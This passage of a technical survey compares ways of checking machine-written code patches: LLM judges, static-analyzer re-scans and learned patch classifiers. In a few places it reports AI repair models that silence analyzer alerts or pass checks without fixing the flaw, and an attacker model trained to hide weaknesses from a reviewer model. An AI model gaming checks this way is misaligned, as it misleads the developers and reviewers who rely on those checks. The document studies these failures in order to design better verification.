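Accepting a patch correctly also takes more work than rejecting one, because the judge must check every requirement without missing a violation. To reject a patch, it needs to find only one violated requirement, which it names in its justification so that a person can check it. Of the 25 cases where the judge and the raters disagreed, Shi and colleagues attribute 10 to requirements that the judge overlooked, 9 to unnecessary changes and 6 to ambiguous rubrics.

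They propose a rule that any patch containing unnecessary changes is invalid. The rule would make verdicts more consistent, but it seems inconsistent with their own corrections, which deleted demands for minimal changes from the drafts. A rejection under this rule would also give a security reviewer no information about the defect. If the question is whether the vulnerability is gone, the prompt could instead include an instruction to ignore harmless extra edits.

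A stricter question can reverse the asymmetry. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai et al., 2026) uses a judge on patches for Linux kernel crashes. The judge receives the developer's fix and commit message and gives several verdicts on each patch, and the majority decides. Its prompt lets it call two patches equivalent only if their structure and logic are exactly the same, apart from variable names. Agents stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches matched the developer's this closely. An acceptance under this rule is strong evidence that a patch is correct, provided the developer's fix is sound, but a rejection is weak evidence that it is wrong, because a valid alternative would also be rejected. The rule helps to detect models that have memorised published fixes, which is one of the paper's aims, but it would be a poor way to decide which patches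 to discard.

### What the judge objects to

Shi and colleagues also ran their judge on all 504 patches that passed the bug-reproduction test. It rejected 219 of them, or 43.5%. They used a language model to group its justifications into four kinds:

| Reason for rejection | Share of the 219 rejections |
|---|---|
| Violates another requirement in the rubric | 60.6% |
| Does not address the root cause | 26.6% |
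| Fixes only part of the problem | 7.3% |
| Introduces a new problem | 5.5% |

The largest group of rejections involves issues such as coding style, memory-management conventions and performance. Some of these patches may have removed the defect in a way the rubric did not allow. The root-cause group includes patches that suppressed the sanitizer's error or changed production code to work around bad test data. Together with the partial fixes, this group makes up about a third of the rejections, or roughly 74 patches.

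The 31% false-acceptance rate therefore measures how often the judge approves a patch that Google's reviewers would send back for any reason. The study gives no separate false-acceptance rate for symptom fixes. That rate could be lower, since hiding an error is a more serious fault than choosing the wrong kind of initialiser, or higher, since spotting a symptom fix requires understanding how the program reached the bad state. A tester can measure it by removing the style requirements from the rubric and relabelling the patches for root cause alone.

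Some rejections were plainly mistaken. For five patches, the justification mentioned a compilation error, although all five had compiled and passed the test. The rubric required an updated header and accompanying new dependencies, but the patches needed neither.

### When 80% agreement means very little

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2025) compares language-model judges with tests on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. Each vulnerability comes with a PoC and unit tests that run in an isolated environment. The judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, received the candidate patch, the developer's fix and a description of the vulnerability, and returned "success" or "fail" with a reason.

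Each judge assessed patches from three models, and its verdicts matched the test results for 76.3% to 81.1% of them. Wei and colleagues prefer tests but consider a judge a practical substitute when an approximate answer is enough.

Their own figures give reason for more caution, because few of the patches worked. A judge that always answered "fail" would have matched the tests almost as often or more often:

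| Model that wrote the patches | Patches that passed the tests, of 230 | Agreement, GPT-4.1 as judge | Agreement, Gemini 2.5 as judge | Agreement if the answer were always "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 81.1% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 52 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 80.4% | 79.5% | 80.9% |

In five of the six comparisons the constant answer wins, although it never accepts a working patch.

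When GPT-4.1 judged its own patches, it accepted 32, while 43 passed the tests, and the two methods disagreed on about 43 patches. These published totals imply that the judge accepted about 16 patches that passed and 16 that failed, and rejected about 27 that passed. Raw agreement was 81%, but Cohen's kappa was only about 0.32. The false-acceptance rate was low, at roughly 9%, because the judge accepted very few patches, and it rejected most of the working ones.

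The choice of judge also mattered. Wei and colleagues ran both judges on GPT-4.1's patches for a larger set of 1,000 vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 rated 160 of the patches equivalent to the developer's fix, and Gemini 2.5 rated 254. The results show no sign that the judges favoured their own model's patches. On the set with tests, Gemini 2.5 accepted fewer of its own patches than of GPT-4.1's, although more of its own had passed the tests.

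One falsely accepted patch was for CVE-2019-19499 in Grafana, a program for displaying data on dashboards. The patch changed how Grafana builds the settings for a database connection. The judge returned "success", with the explanation that a standard configuration object was safer than a hand-assembled string. But the new code used the name `url`, which the file did not define, so the program did not compile.

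A tester can avoid such mistakes by building the program and running the PoC before asking the judge, as Google's experiment effectively did. PatchEval is a limited guide to the judge's value after these checks, because many of its bad patches would fail them and the rest would be harder to assess. The tests also have gaps, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct rejections of overfitted patches.

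### Letting the judge read the code

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, measured what a judge gains from seeing more of the program. They asked the judge whether each of 200 agent-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, would produce the same test results as the reference patch. They intend such verdicts partly as training rewards.

In the simplest set-up, the judge was given the problem statement and the two patches and answered in a single call. The second set-up added the full text of every file the patches modified. In the other two set-ups, the judge was an agent that could search the repository for up to 100 steps. It could read the tests for the fix and run small Python scripts of its own, but it could not run the project's code or look at the version history.

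| Set-up | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Single call with the modified files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent that explores the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent that explores and fills in a template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access to the repository alone made no real difference for the stronger model. Half a percentage point corresponds to one patch. The template helped both models much more but roughly doubled the number of steps.

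The template makes the judge write down what each patch changes. For each test, the judge must then state whether each patch would pass and support the claim with a trace of the execution. If it concludes that the patches differ, it must name a test that shows the difference.

Ugare and Chandra illustrate the effect with a bug that made Django, a Python web framework, format two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000. One patch called `format()` on the year. Without the template, the judge treated this as Python's built-in function and classified the patches as equivalent. With the template, it searched for the definition and found that the file had its own `format` function, which takes a date and fails on a number.

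On a harder set of 170 pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. Ugare and Chandra chose many of these pairs because the patches looked alike but differed in their test results. As with Google's corrected rubrics, most of the improvement came from recognising good patches. The published rates correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. Wrong verdicts fell from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs but only from 15 to 12 on the non-equivalent ones, so the judge still called 17% of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent.

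The remaining errors were of three main kinds. In some, the judge assumed what a function did without tracing it to the end. In others, it guessed the behaviour of an outside library from a function's name because the source was missing. It also sometimes found a real difference between two patches but dismissed it as irrelevant. This third kind of error is worrying for security, because an attacker may be able to exploit even a small difference.

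These were ordinary Python bugs, and the labels came from tests, so the 93% is weak evidence about root causes in C programs. SWE-bench fixes may also have been in the models' training data. The template should still be easy to adapt to vulnerabilities. The judge could list every path that reaches the defect and explain why the patch makes each one safe. In mruby, it would go through each virtual machine routine that reads arguments, including those the agent left unguarded. Ugare and Chandra did not test such a version.

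### Asking several questions

A tester can also put several different questions to the same model. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built a judge called SWE-Judge from five kinds of prompt:

- Rate the patch directly, with or without a reference.
- Rate it, then check the reasons and adjust the score.
- Decide whether it is equivalent to the reference.
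- Write tests and work out, without running them, whether the patch would pass.
- List what makes the reference correct and check whether the patch has the same properties.

The system tries combinations of these prompts on ten labelled examples, keeps the combination that best matches the labels, and averages its scores. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On 189 patches from automated repair tools, simply asking the model for a correctness score gave results that correlated with human ratings at 0.35 to 0.39. Averaging the scores from all the prompts raised the correlation to 0.61, and the chosen combination reached 0.78. That combination agreed with individual raters slightly more (average Cohen's kappa of 0.67) than the raters agreed with each other (0.60).

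The improvement from averaging is easier to trust than the improvement from selection, because ten examples are too few to distinguish reliably among 57 possible combinations. A tester should therefore check the selected combination on new patches. A correlation also doesn't measure the false-acceptance rate. The patches were for general bugs, where human raters may agree on correctness more easily than they would for a subtle vulnerability.

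Separate questions worked well for vulnerability patches in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*. Access-control flaws suit a language-model judge because the program runs normally while giving the wrong user access, so a sanitizer doesn't detect them. The judge labelled each patch for four kinds of failure: content, mechanism, coverage and position. Content and mechanism failures were the most common. The models that wrote the patches could usually find a plausible place for the check, but had more trouble working out who should have access and enforcing that in a way that fitted the project.

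Human auditors then labelled a sample without seeing the model's answers or one another's. The model matched their majority on 416 of 432 labels (96.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Chance agreement, calculated from these two figures, was only about 50%, so a constant answer would have done badly. Unlike in PatchEval, raw agreement does not overstate the model's performance here.

This is much better than Google's 0.57, but the tasks differ. The auditors had written coding rules for each kind of failure, and answering one narrow question is easier than judging a whole patch. Errors also accumulate when a tester combines the answers. The 432 labels cover 108 patches, so the 16 disagreements could affect up to 16 patches, or 15%. Still, the method would suit a case like mruby, where a judge asked only whether the patch is valid can approve a sensible type check. A separate question about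 coverage would make it check the other routines that read the same arguments.

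## Re-running a static analyzer on the patched code

Many repairs start from a static analyzer's alert, and the easiest way to check the patch is to run the analyzer again. The patch passes if the alert is gone. This check needs no PoC, reference patch or rubric. The reliability of a pass depends on the analysis that produced the alert, which for many security flaws is taint analysis.

### How taint analysis follows a value

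Taint analysis checks whether data from an untrusted place (the *source*), such as a field in a web request, can reach a dangerous operation (the *sink*), such as a call that opens a file or runs a shell command. CodeQL, the analyzer behind GitHub's code scanning, uses the term *barrier* for code in between that makes the data safe. Such code is also known as a sanitizer, but that term also refers to the unrelated checks that compilers insert to detect memory errors.

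Suppose a web application lets users download reports. A function takes a file name from the request, adds it to the path of the reports folder and opens the result. A user who asks for `../../etc/passwd` then gets a file from outside the folder. The analyzer finds the flaw as follows:

1. It marks the file name as tainted because the name comes from the request.
2. It follows the name through assignments, function parameters and return values.
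3. It also marks any value built from the name, such as the full path.
4. It stops at a barrier, such as a test that the path lies inside the reports folder. It stops only on the branch where the test succeeds.
5. It issues an alert if a tainted value reaches the call that opens the file.

The analyzer can follow a value only through code it reads. It usually doesn't read the standard library or third-party packages, because the source may be missing or the analysis would take too long. For these functions it relies on *library summaries*, hand-written descriptions of how a function passes taint from its inputs to its outputs. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains that a call without a summary passes on no taint. This deliberate compromise keeps the analysis fast and limits false alarms, but the analyzer can miss real flows as a result.

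### What a vanished alert can mean

If the alert on the download function disappears after a patch, there are at least five possible explanations:

- **The patch fixed the flaw.** The function now tests the path, and the analyzer recognises the test as a barrier.
- **The patch deleted the code.** Without the function there is no alert, but users can't download reports either.
- **The patch suppressed the alert.** A comment or a configuration file now makes the analyzer ignore it, and the program behaves as before.
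- **The analyzer lost track of the flow.** The file name still reaches the dangerous call, but on the way it passes through something that the analyzer does not model.
- **The analyzer did not process the code.** The patch may have broken the build, for example, and a file that the analyzer cannot read produces no alerts.

A reviewer can see deletion and suppression in the diff, but a lost flow is harder to notice because the change may look like an ordinary edit. Deletion is also common enough to cause trouble for repair tools that learn from old commits. *PredicateFix* (Xiao, Zhou et al., 2025), which describes a system for repairing alerts, notes that collections of historical patches often contain changes that removed an alert by coincidence, for instance by deleting the function or switching to another library.

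A rule can also define safe code too broadly for judging patches. Xiao and colleagues discuss CVE-2020-13946 in the database Apache Cassandra, whose remote-management server accepted any Java object as login credentials. An attacker could send an object that ran code when the server unpacked it. The developers added a setting that allows only text. CodeQL's rule for this flaw treats code as safe if it uses either of two setting names, whatever the value.

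Xiao and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a program that contains the setting is usually safe. That holds for a first scan, because few people add such an obscure setting by accident. The assumption is less reliable when the patch's author was trying to clear the alert. GPT-4o followed the rule's documentation and used a setting that works only in Java 10 and later, although the project also had to run on Java 8. The rule lists that setting's name as acceptable, so the patch could pass a re-scan without protecting the project's Java 8 users.

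The analyzer can also keep reporting a flaw after a patch has fixed it. This can happen when the patch calls the project's own function for checking paths and the analyzer does not recognise that function as a barrier. A repair agent that has to clear the alert would then keep editing code that already works.

### Why a missing check may match no rule

Taint analysis can detect some missing checks. If a download function doesn't check the file path, the analyzer reports that a tainted value reaches a dangerous call without passing through a barrier. But the rule needs that dangerous call. An application that lets any user delete another user's account calls the same delete function that it would rightly call for an administrator. Nothing in that code is dangerous in itself, so a rule would have to include the project's policy on who may delete accounts.

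*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a case in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux. The fix for CVE-2020-0556 makes a function refuse connections from devices that have not bonded with the computer. Two devices bond by pairing and storing each other's keys. CodeQL releases from 2021, 2024 and 2026 reported nothing in the changed files before or after the fix. Tang and colleagues read two of CodeQL's rules that deal with authentication. One applies only when untrusted data reaches a condition that contains a hard-coded address, and the other only when it reaches a known privileged operation. A missing bonding test involves neither. CodeQL had also had trouble processing the file, so the lack of a suitable rule may not fully explain the result.

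An analyzer may also miss a defect that one of its rules targets. In Nagios, a program for monitoring servers, a request without a space caused one function to pass a null pointer (a pointer to nothing) to three others, which then tried to use it. The developers added a null test to each of the three. Tang and colleagues copied the old and new versions of these functions into a small test program and scanned it with a CodeQL rule for missing null tests. The rule found a null pointer they had planted but reported none of the three old functions or their patched versions. By default, CodeQL treats a pointer as valid unless it finds contrary evidence within the same function, and here the null came from the caller.

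Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give an idea of how common such misses are. They had 12 language models write programs for 899 tasks, each with tests for both function and security. Static analyzers reported the relevant type of weakness in only 15% of the programs that worked but failed a security test, and in 12% of the secure programs, so a clean scan was almost no evidence that a program was secure.

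Those were first scans of new code. A re-scan should do better when the analyzer reported the defect before the patch, because the earlier alert shows that some rule covers it. Without an earlier alert, the lack of one after the patch is no evidence of a fix. mruby is probably such a case, where the bad argument count is passed through bytecode and an analyzer may report nothing on the vulnerable version or on either patch.

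### Repair tools that stop at a clean scan

Some repair tools nevertheless use the re-scan as their main evidence of success. The best known is Copilot Autofix, which GitHub announced in November 2023 as code scanning autofix. When CodeQL finds a problem, the tool gives a language model the alert's description and location and asks it for a fix. According to GitHub, the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in April 2026.

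GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) introduces the company's framework for evaluating AI-suggested fixes. GitHub explains in its documentation that it merges every suggested change unedited, then runs code scanning and the project's unit tests on the result. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, a suggestion succeeds if the original alert is gone, no new alert has appeared and the tests still pass.

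The unit tests make this check much better than a re-scan alone. They should catch a patch that deletes the download function, if at least one test downloads a report. But unit tests check what the program is supposed to do and seldom include an attack. A patch that stops the analyzer from tracing the file name, but keeps downloads working, would meet all three conditions without fixing the vulnerability.

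GitHub has since added an agent that can work on an alert for longer and checks its own fixes by re-running CodeQL. GitHub warns in its July 2026 documentation that the agent cannot confirm fixes for alerts from custom rules or from the larger "security-extended" set, because it uses the standard set of rules. Those alerts would be absent from the re-scan whether or not the patch fixed the problem.

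According to Microsoft's documentation on Autofix, an alert closes automatically after the next scan "if the fix removes the underlying vulnerability". However, the scan shows only that the rule no longer matches, which doesn't establish that the vulnerability is gone. Microsoft also advises developers to review and test every generated fix before merging it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used clean scans to measure security in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. They changed small parts of language models to make them write safer code, then measured the "security ratio", the share of distinct, compilable outputs that CodeQL classifies as secure. A program that leaves out the risky feature altogether counts as secure by this measure. They partly addressed this by testing separately whether the models still wrote working code, and by running another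 benchmark that requires a program to be both secure and correct. The security ratio could still rise if the edited models wrote more code that CodeQL cannot analyze.

### How often a clean verdict hides an exploit

Finding out how often a clean verdict is wrong requires attacking the code that received it. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Peer Pressure* while training two kinds of model against each other. An attacker model changes a real web application. In some tasks it has to complete development work while hiding a weakness of a given type, and in others it makes a harmless edit of similar size. A reviewer model then tries to tell which changes contain a weakness.

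The system builds each changed application in an isolated container, runs the tests and sends a real exploit to the running program. A static analyzer also compares the code before and after the change. Pahwa and colleagues kept the analyzer's verdict out of the training reward, so neither model could learn to satisfy it. They then compared the static verdicts with the exploit results on 600 diffs:

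| | Exploit works | Exploit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer reports a weakness | 390 | 35 | 425 |
| Analyzer reports nothing | 19 | 156 | 175 |
| Total | 409 | 191 | 600 |

The two methods agreed on 91% of the diffs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. The analyzer missed 19 of the 409 exploitable changes, a false-acceptance rate of 4.6%. It also reported a weakness in 35 (18.3%) of the 191 changes where the exploit failed.

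Someone who relies on a clean scan sees only the 175 changes in the second row, and 19 of those (11%) contained a working exploit. This is higher than 4.6% because exploitable changes made up more than two thirds of the sample. If only one change in five were exploitable and the analyzer's error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of the changes with clean scans would contain an exploit.

The error rates might differ for repair patches. Pahwa and colleagues' diffs introduce a weakness into working code, whereas a repair patch tries to remove one and may remove only part of it. The diffs also involve web applications, where an attack often follows a clear path from a request to a dangerous call, while the path to a memory error in C is often less clear.

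The choice of weaknesses probably also helped the analyzer. Pahwa and colleagues used a list of known sources and sinks to find many of the places to attack, and the static check uses the same list. In the application that provided most of their training results, they found 38 of the 60 places with this list alone. A sample of vulnerabilities people found by other means would probably include more that the analyzer cannot recognise.

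The attacker was also not trying to fool the analyzer, whereas a repair agent that must produce a clean re-scan works directly from the alert. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, a language model given the alert made edits that silenced it for 26.2% of 172 real flows without fixing the flaw. When the same model refactored the code without being given the alert, it silenced none.

Each exploit tests for one type of weakness, and Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss attacks that need several steps or a particular program state. Some of the 35 supposed false alarms may therefore be real, and some of the 156 changes that both methods passed may also be vulnerable, so the 11% is best read as a minimum for this sample.

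### Whether the alert concerns the defect

A re-scan also depends on the original alert identifying the right defect. Tang and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, using 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs from 1,116 projects, dated 2016 to 2025. Half were vulnerable and half contained the developers' fix. They scanned each version with CodeQL, Semgrep, which mostly matches patterns in the source, and Infer, which summarises what each function does to memory. They counted a version as "vulnerable" if the tool issued at least one relevant alert in the files under comparison, normally those a commit had changed.

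| Analyzer and release | Vulnerable versions with an alert | Fixed versions with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer 1.1, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer 1.2, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer 1.3, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Except for Infer 1.2, the tools flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code. Newer releases of CodeQL found more vulnerable versions only because they issued more alerts on vulnerable and fixed code alike. Infer 1.2 distinguished the two groups somewhat, but it reported nothing on 90% of the vulnerable versions, and the next release no longer distinguished them better than the other tools did.

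These figures rule out the crudest form of the check, which accepts a patch if the changed files have no alerts. They are weaker evidence about whether one particular alert disappears after a fix. Tang and colleagues looked at individual alerts in the projects where a tool's score had fallen most steeply from one year to another. Only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts were on a line that the developers' fix had changed, although 610 of the Infer alerts were in a changed file. Semgrep issued alerts in nine of the cases they examined, and none of those alerts concerned the defect that the developers repaired.

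These proportions probably exaggerate the problem. Tang and colleagues chose the steepest drops, where irrelevant alerts that appear and disappear would have the greatest effect. One file in Slurm, a job scheduler for computing clusters, had 298 Infer alerts and appears in the sample under two years, so it seems to account for most of the 620. An alert can also concern the right defect without being on a changed line. A taint alert usually marks the sink, but the fix may be in another function, as the mruby fix was far from the crash.

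The individual cases are more convincing. In libiec61850, a library for controlling electrical substations, the developers fixed a vulnerability by adding a check of the packet size. Each of the three Infer releases had issued two alerts on the vulnerable version, both about a stored value in a different source file that was never used. In libxml2, which processes XML documents, Semgrep reported eight uses of memory after it was freed. The rule was written for the C++ operator `delete`, but the code was in C and had a variable called `delete`. A patch that renamed the variable would probably clear all eight alerts without making the program safer.

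Re-running an analyzer can be misleading even when the patch is correct, as it was for HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. Its developers fixed a flaw by rejecting requests with an empty Content-Length header, which should give the size of the message. CodeQL's 2024 release flagged a nearby overflow test both before and after the fix, which did not change that test. An automatic check that required the alert to disappear would have rejected the fix. The 2026 release issued an alert only on the fixed version, which could make the fix look like the cause of the problem.

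A scan can also finish successfully after analysing very little. Every Semgrep run in the study reported success, but 79% of the cases had parsing errors or rules that timed out, and in 109 cases Semgrep scanned no files. An Infer run on the machine emulator QEMU reported success with no alerts after processing no source files or functions. If a patch breaks the build, the re-scan may likewise report no alerts because it analysed little or no code.

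### A procedure for the re-scan

A tester can rule out most of the misleading explanations for a vanished alert before running an exploit:

1. **Scan the vulnerable version and find an alert about the defect.** For a taint alert, the source, the sink and the path between them should match the vulnerability report. If no alert does, a re-scan cannot help.
2. **Use the same version, rules and settings for both scans.** Tang and colleagues cite an experiment with 114 versions of CodeQL in which 21 known vulnerabilities went undetected after a change of version. An upgrade between the two scans could therefore remove the alert without any change to the code. The rules must include the one that produced the original alert.
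3. **Compare how much code the two scans covered.** The logs should show that the analyzer processed the relevant files both times, without new parsing errors or timeouts. "Success" is not enough.
4. **Look for the same alert, and for new ones.** Match alerts by rule, function, source and sink, because line numbers change. In HAProxy, the same alert moved from line 57 to line 64. A new alert of the same type nearby may be the old flaw in a different place.
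5. **Check that the code still exists and still does its job.** Read the diff for deleted functions, suppression comments and changes to the analyzer's configuration. Then run the tests, preferably including one that uses the affected feature.
6. **Confirm the result by execution.** Run the PoC and related inputs on the patched program. If the vulnerability came from an alert and nobody has written a PoC, write one and make sure that it works on the vulnerable version first.

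If the alert remains after step 4, the patch may still be correct. The tester should find out whether the new check covers every path to the sink and whether the analyzer recognises it as a barrier. Adding a project's own checking function to the analyzer's rules can remove a false alert, but the tester must then rescan both versions with the new rules.

Step 6 takes the most work, though less for a web application that is already running for its tests. Pahwa and colleagues' exploit check then needs only one more request per type of weakness. They wrote the exploits before training began, because a model that supplied both the patch and its exploit could choose an exploit that gave a favorable result. For the same reason, an agent that repairs code should not also write the only PoC used to check its patch.

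## Classifying patches from the diff

A patch classifier can judge a new patch in seconds without an alert, PoC or reference patch, but it must first be trained on patches that people have labelled. The recent studies take these patches from Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs in 17 open-source Java projects. These are ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

### From a diff to a verdict

One of these bugs, Lang-59, is in Commons Lang, a library of Java utilities. A method writes text into a field of fixed width. If the text is at least as long as the field, the method should copy only the first `width` characters, but it copied all `strLen` characters. The developers fixed this by replacing `strLen` with `width` in the copy call. The repair tool CapGen produced a patch that passes the tests but still copies `strLen` characters.

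To judge the developers' patch, a classifier needs four things:

1. Labelled examples. People collect plausible patches for many bugs and mark each one correct or overfitting. "Correct" usually means that the patch behaves like the developers' fix.
2. A representation, which turns the change into numbers. Hand-made features might record that the patch replaces one variable, in a method call, inside an `if` statement. Token embeddings turn each word of the code into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. A syntax tree adds how the parts of the code nest. A data-flow graph adds where values come from. Before the patch, it has an edge from the line that sets `strLen` to the copying call, and the patch removes that edge.
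3. A trained model. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.
4. A threshold. The model returns a probability that the patch is correct, and the usual cut-off is 0.5. A higher cut-off would let through fewer overfitted patches but reject more correct ones.

### Hand-made features, language models and graphs

Three classifiers from before 2025 are the usual baselines. ODS computes 202 hand-chosen features, mostly from the syntax trees of the old and new code. APPT fine-tunes BERT, an early language model, together with a small classifier. LLM4PatchCorrect gives a larger language model some labelled patches and information such as error descriptions and failed tests, then asks whether the new patch is correct. SWE-RM and R4P, trained scorers for coding agents, belong to separate work on rewards for training.

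Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* that language models lose information when they treat code as a plain sequence of words. The researchers build a graph of the method that the patch changes. Its nodes are the statements and the variables in assignments. Its edges show which values a statement uses and which conditions decide whether it runs.

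The nodes also carry attributes, which for a changed line include the size of the edit, how statistically unusual the code looks, and whether the change matches a known bad pattern. A graph neural network turns the graph and its attributes into vectors, which the system combines with a language model's representation of the code. Most of the language model stays frozen during training.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of Defects4J patches. The table gives accuracy in percent, with LLM4PatchCorrect and the graph method both using Llama 3. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the classifier trains on some projects and judges patches from another.

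| Dataset | Correct patches | Overfitted patches | Always answering "overfitted" | APPT | LLM4PatchCorrect | Graph method | Graph method, unseen project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 248 | 654 | 72.5 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 96.4 | 91.7 |
| Merge | 271 | 2,489 | 90.2 | 92.2 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 92.8 |
| Balance | 271 | 271 | 50.0 | 71.8 | 79.2 | 85.8 | 77.2 |
| Lin | 535 | 648 | 54.8 | 79.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 87.9 |

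The graph method wins everywhere, and the graph does seem to help. When Yang and colleagues removed it, accuracy on Balance fell to 78.9%.

The scores on Merge are less impressive than they look, because labeling every patch overfitted would be 90.2% accurate. Balance contains the same correct patches and a sample of the overfitted ones, yet accuracy there is 11 points lower. Some of that drop may come from having less training data. The published Merge figures also conflict. An accuracy of 96.8% means about 88 wrong verdicts in total, but a recall of 95.7% means the classifier accepted about 107 overfitted patches. At least one figure must use a different definition from the paper's.

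*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to the shortage of labelled patches. It starts with 485,106 pieces of unlabelled code and rewrites them using 18 rules that should not change what the code does, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It then trains BERT to give a piece of code and its rewritten version similar vectors, and unrelated pieces different ones. This technique, called contrastive learning, should make the model less sensitive to superficial differences.

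The second stage uses 2,274 labelled patches, which the same rules expand to 10,983. ComPass computes one vector for the old code and one for the new, and compares them in several ways. Subtracting one vector from the other improves accuracy the most. ComPass reached 88.4% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data is used once as the test set. APPT reached 82.0% on the same patches.

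The comparison also includes GPT-3.5, which reached only 62.1%. This is weak evidence against prompting a language model, because GPT-3.5 is old and its prompt was contradictory. It had to set a field called `is_overfitting` to 0 for an overfitted patch and 1 for a genuine fix.

### How much the representation matters

A related team compared representations directly on a set of 2,274 patches with the same make-up. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness*, tested 15 representations with 11 kinds of model. The best results for each type were:

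| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ODS's hand-made features | 75.9% |
| Word weights | 80.4% |
| Sequence of tokens | 82.5% |
| Syntax tree | 82.9% |
| Data-dependency graph | 84.0% |

Word weights count how often each word occurs in the code and give less weight to words that are common everywhere. They score within four points of the best graph representation, even though they ignore word order and so contain almost no information about what the program does. Combining word weights with the token sequence scored 85.4%, slightly better than any single representation.

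Small differences between classifiers' scores deserve little trust. ODS scored 71.0% in this comparison but 61.5% in the ComPass study, although the two studies share some researchers and used the same number of patches.

In the graph models from the same comparison, each node has a type, such as "function definition", and a fragment of the code's text. Models given only the text beat models given only the type in 79 of 85 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that descriptive function names help the models infer what the code does. If so, a misleading name could also lead the models to classify an incorrect patch as correct.

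### Published mistakes

On Lang-59, LLM4PatchCorrect accepted CapGen's overfitted patch and the graph classifier rejected it. Yang and colleagues explain that the patch hardly changes the code, so its text gives a model little information, while the graph provides more. This is plausible, but they did not check whether their classifier would have failed on this patch without the graph.

Both classifiers accepted an overfitted patch that the repair tool Arja wrote for Math-56, a bug in the Commons Math library. The developers had instead replaced a counting loop with a subtraction that calculates the value directly. Two lines of Arja's patch are identical to lines in the surrounding code. Yang and colleagues assume during training that surrounding code is correct, and they think this misled the model. Their explanation is worrying because repair agents often imitate the code around a bug.

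The graph classifier can also reject a correct patch that gives it little context. In Math-59, a function that should return the larger of two numbers used the wrong variable. The repair tool AVATAR made the same correction as the developers, but the classifier rejected it.

ComPass made a mistake that resembles the mruby case. For Lang-7, another Commons Lang bug, it accepted a patch that adds a null check. An earlier line already handles null values, so the new check can never run. The check looks like a sensible precaution, and the classifier cannot execute the code to detect that it does nothing.

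### Developers' patches in the data

Of the 2,274 patches, 1,169 are correct and 1,105 are overfitted. Repair tools wrote only 204 of the correct ones. The other 965 are the developers' own fixes, which both teams added because repair tools produce too few correct patches to balance the data.

A classifier can therefore score well without judging correctness. A rule that accepted every developer's patch and rejected every tool's patch would be right on 2,070 of the 2,274 patches, or 91%, which is higher than the accuracy of ComPass or any classifier in the comparison of representations. Nobody has shown that the classifiers learn to recognise developers' code, but if they did, we would expect plain word weights to work well, as they do.

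Someone who uses a classifier to check a repair tool will only give it that tool's patches, so the obvious test is to report results on tool-generated patches separately. This dataset has 1,309 of them, and about 16% are correct.

### Scores on realistic proportions

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tests detection techniques on patches that repair tools produce in normal use. Within each of its two datasets, every tool ran in the same environment with the same budget, and nobody added developers' patches or adjusted the balance of correct and incorrect patches. The first dataset, "classical", has 819 patches that ten older tools generated for 92 bugs. The second has 170 patches that RepairLLaMA, a tool that uses a language model, generated for 50 bugs. The bugs in both datasets again come from Defects4J.

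Williams and colleagues chose six detectors, which did not include the graph method or ComPass. Two of the six are learned classifiers: LLM4PatchCorrect and an earlier method that feeds BERT-style embeddings to a standard classifier. One of the other four crashed on more than half of the classical patches, so they left it out of the main comparison.

LLM4PatchCorrect was the most accurate of the remaining five on both datasets:

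| | Classical | RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 62% |
| Accuracy of always answering "overfitted" | 84% | 63% |
| Overfitted patches accepted (false-acceptance rate) | 13% | 23% |
| Correct patches rejected | 55% | 63% |
| Share of accepted patches that were correct | 40% | 49% |

Yang and colleagues used nearly the same set-up, with the language model StarCoder, and measured 92.6% accuracy for LLM4PatchCorrect on the Wang dataset. The BERT-based classifier did worse. Of the classical patches, it accepted 27% of the correct ones and 29% of the overfitted ones, so its verdicts did not help tell the two apart.

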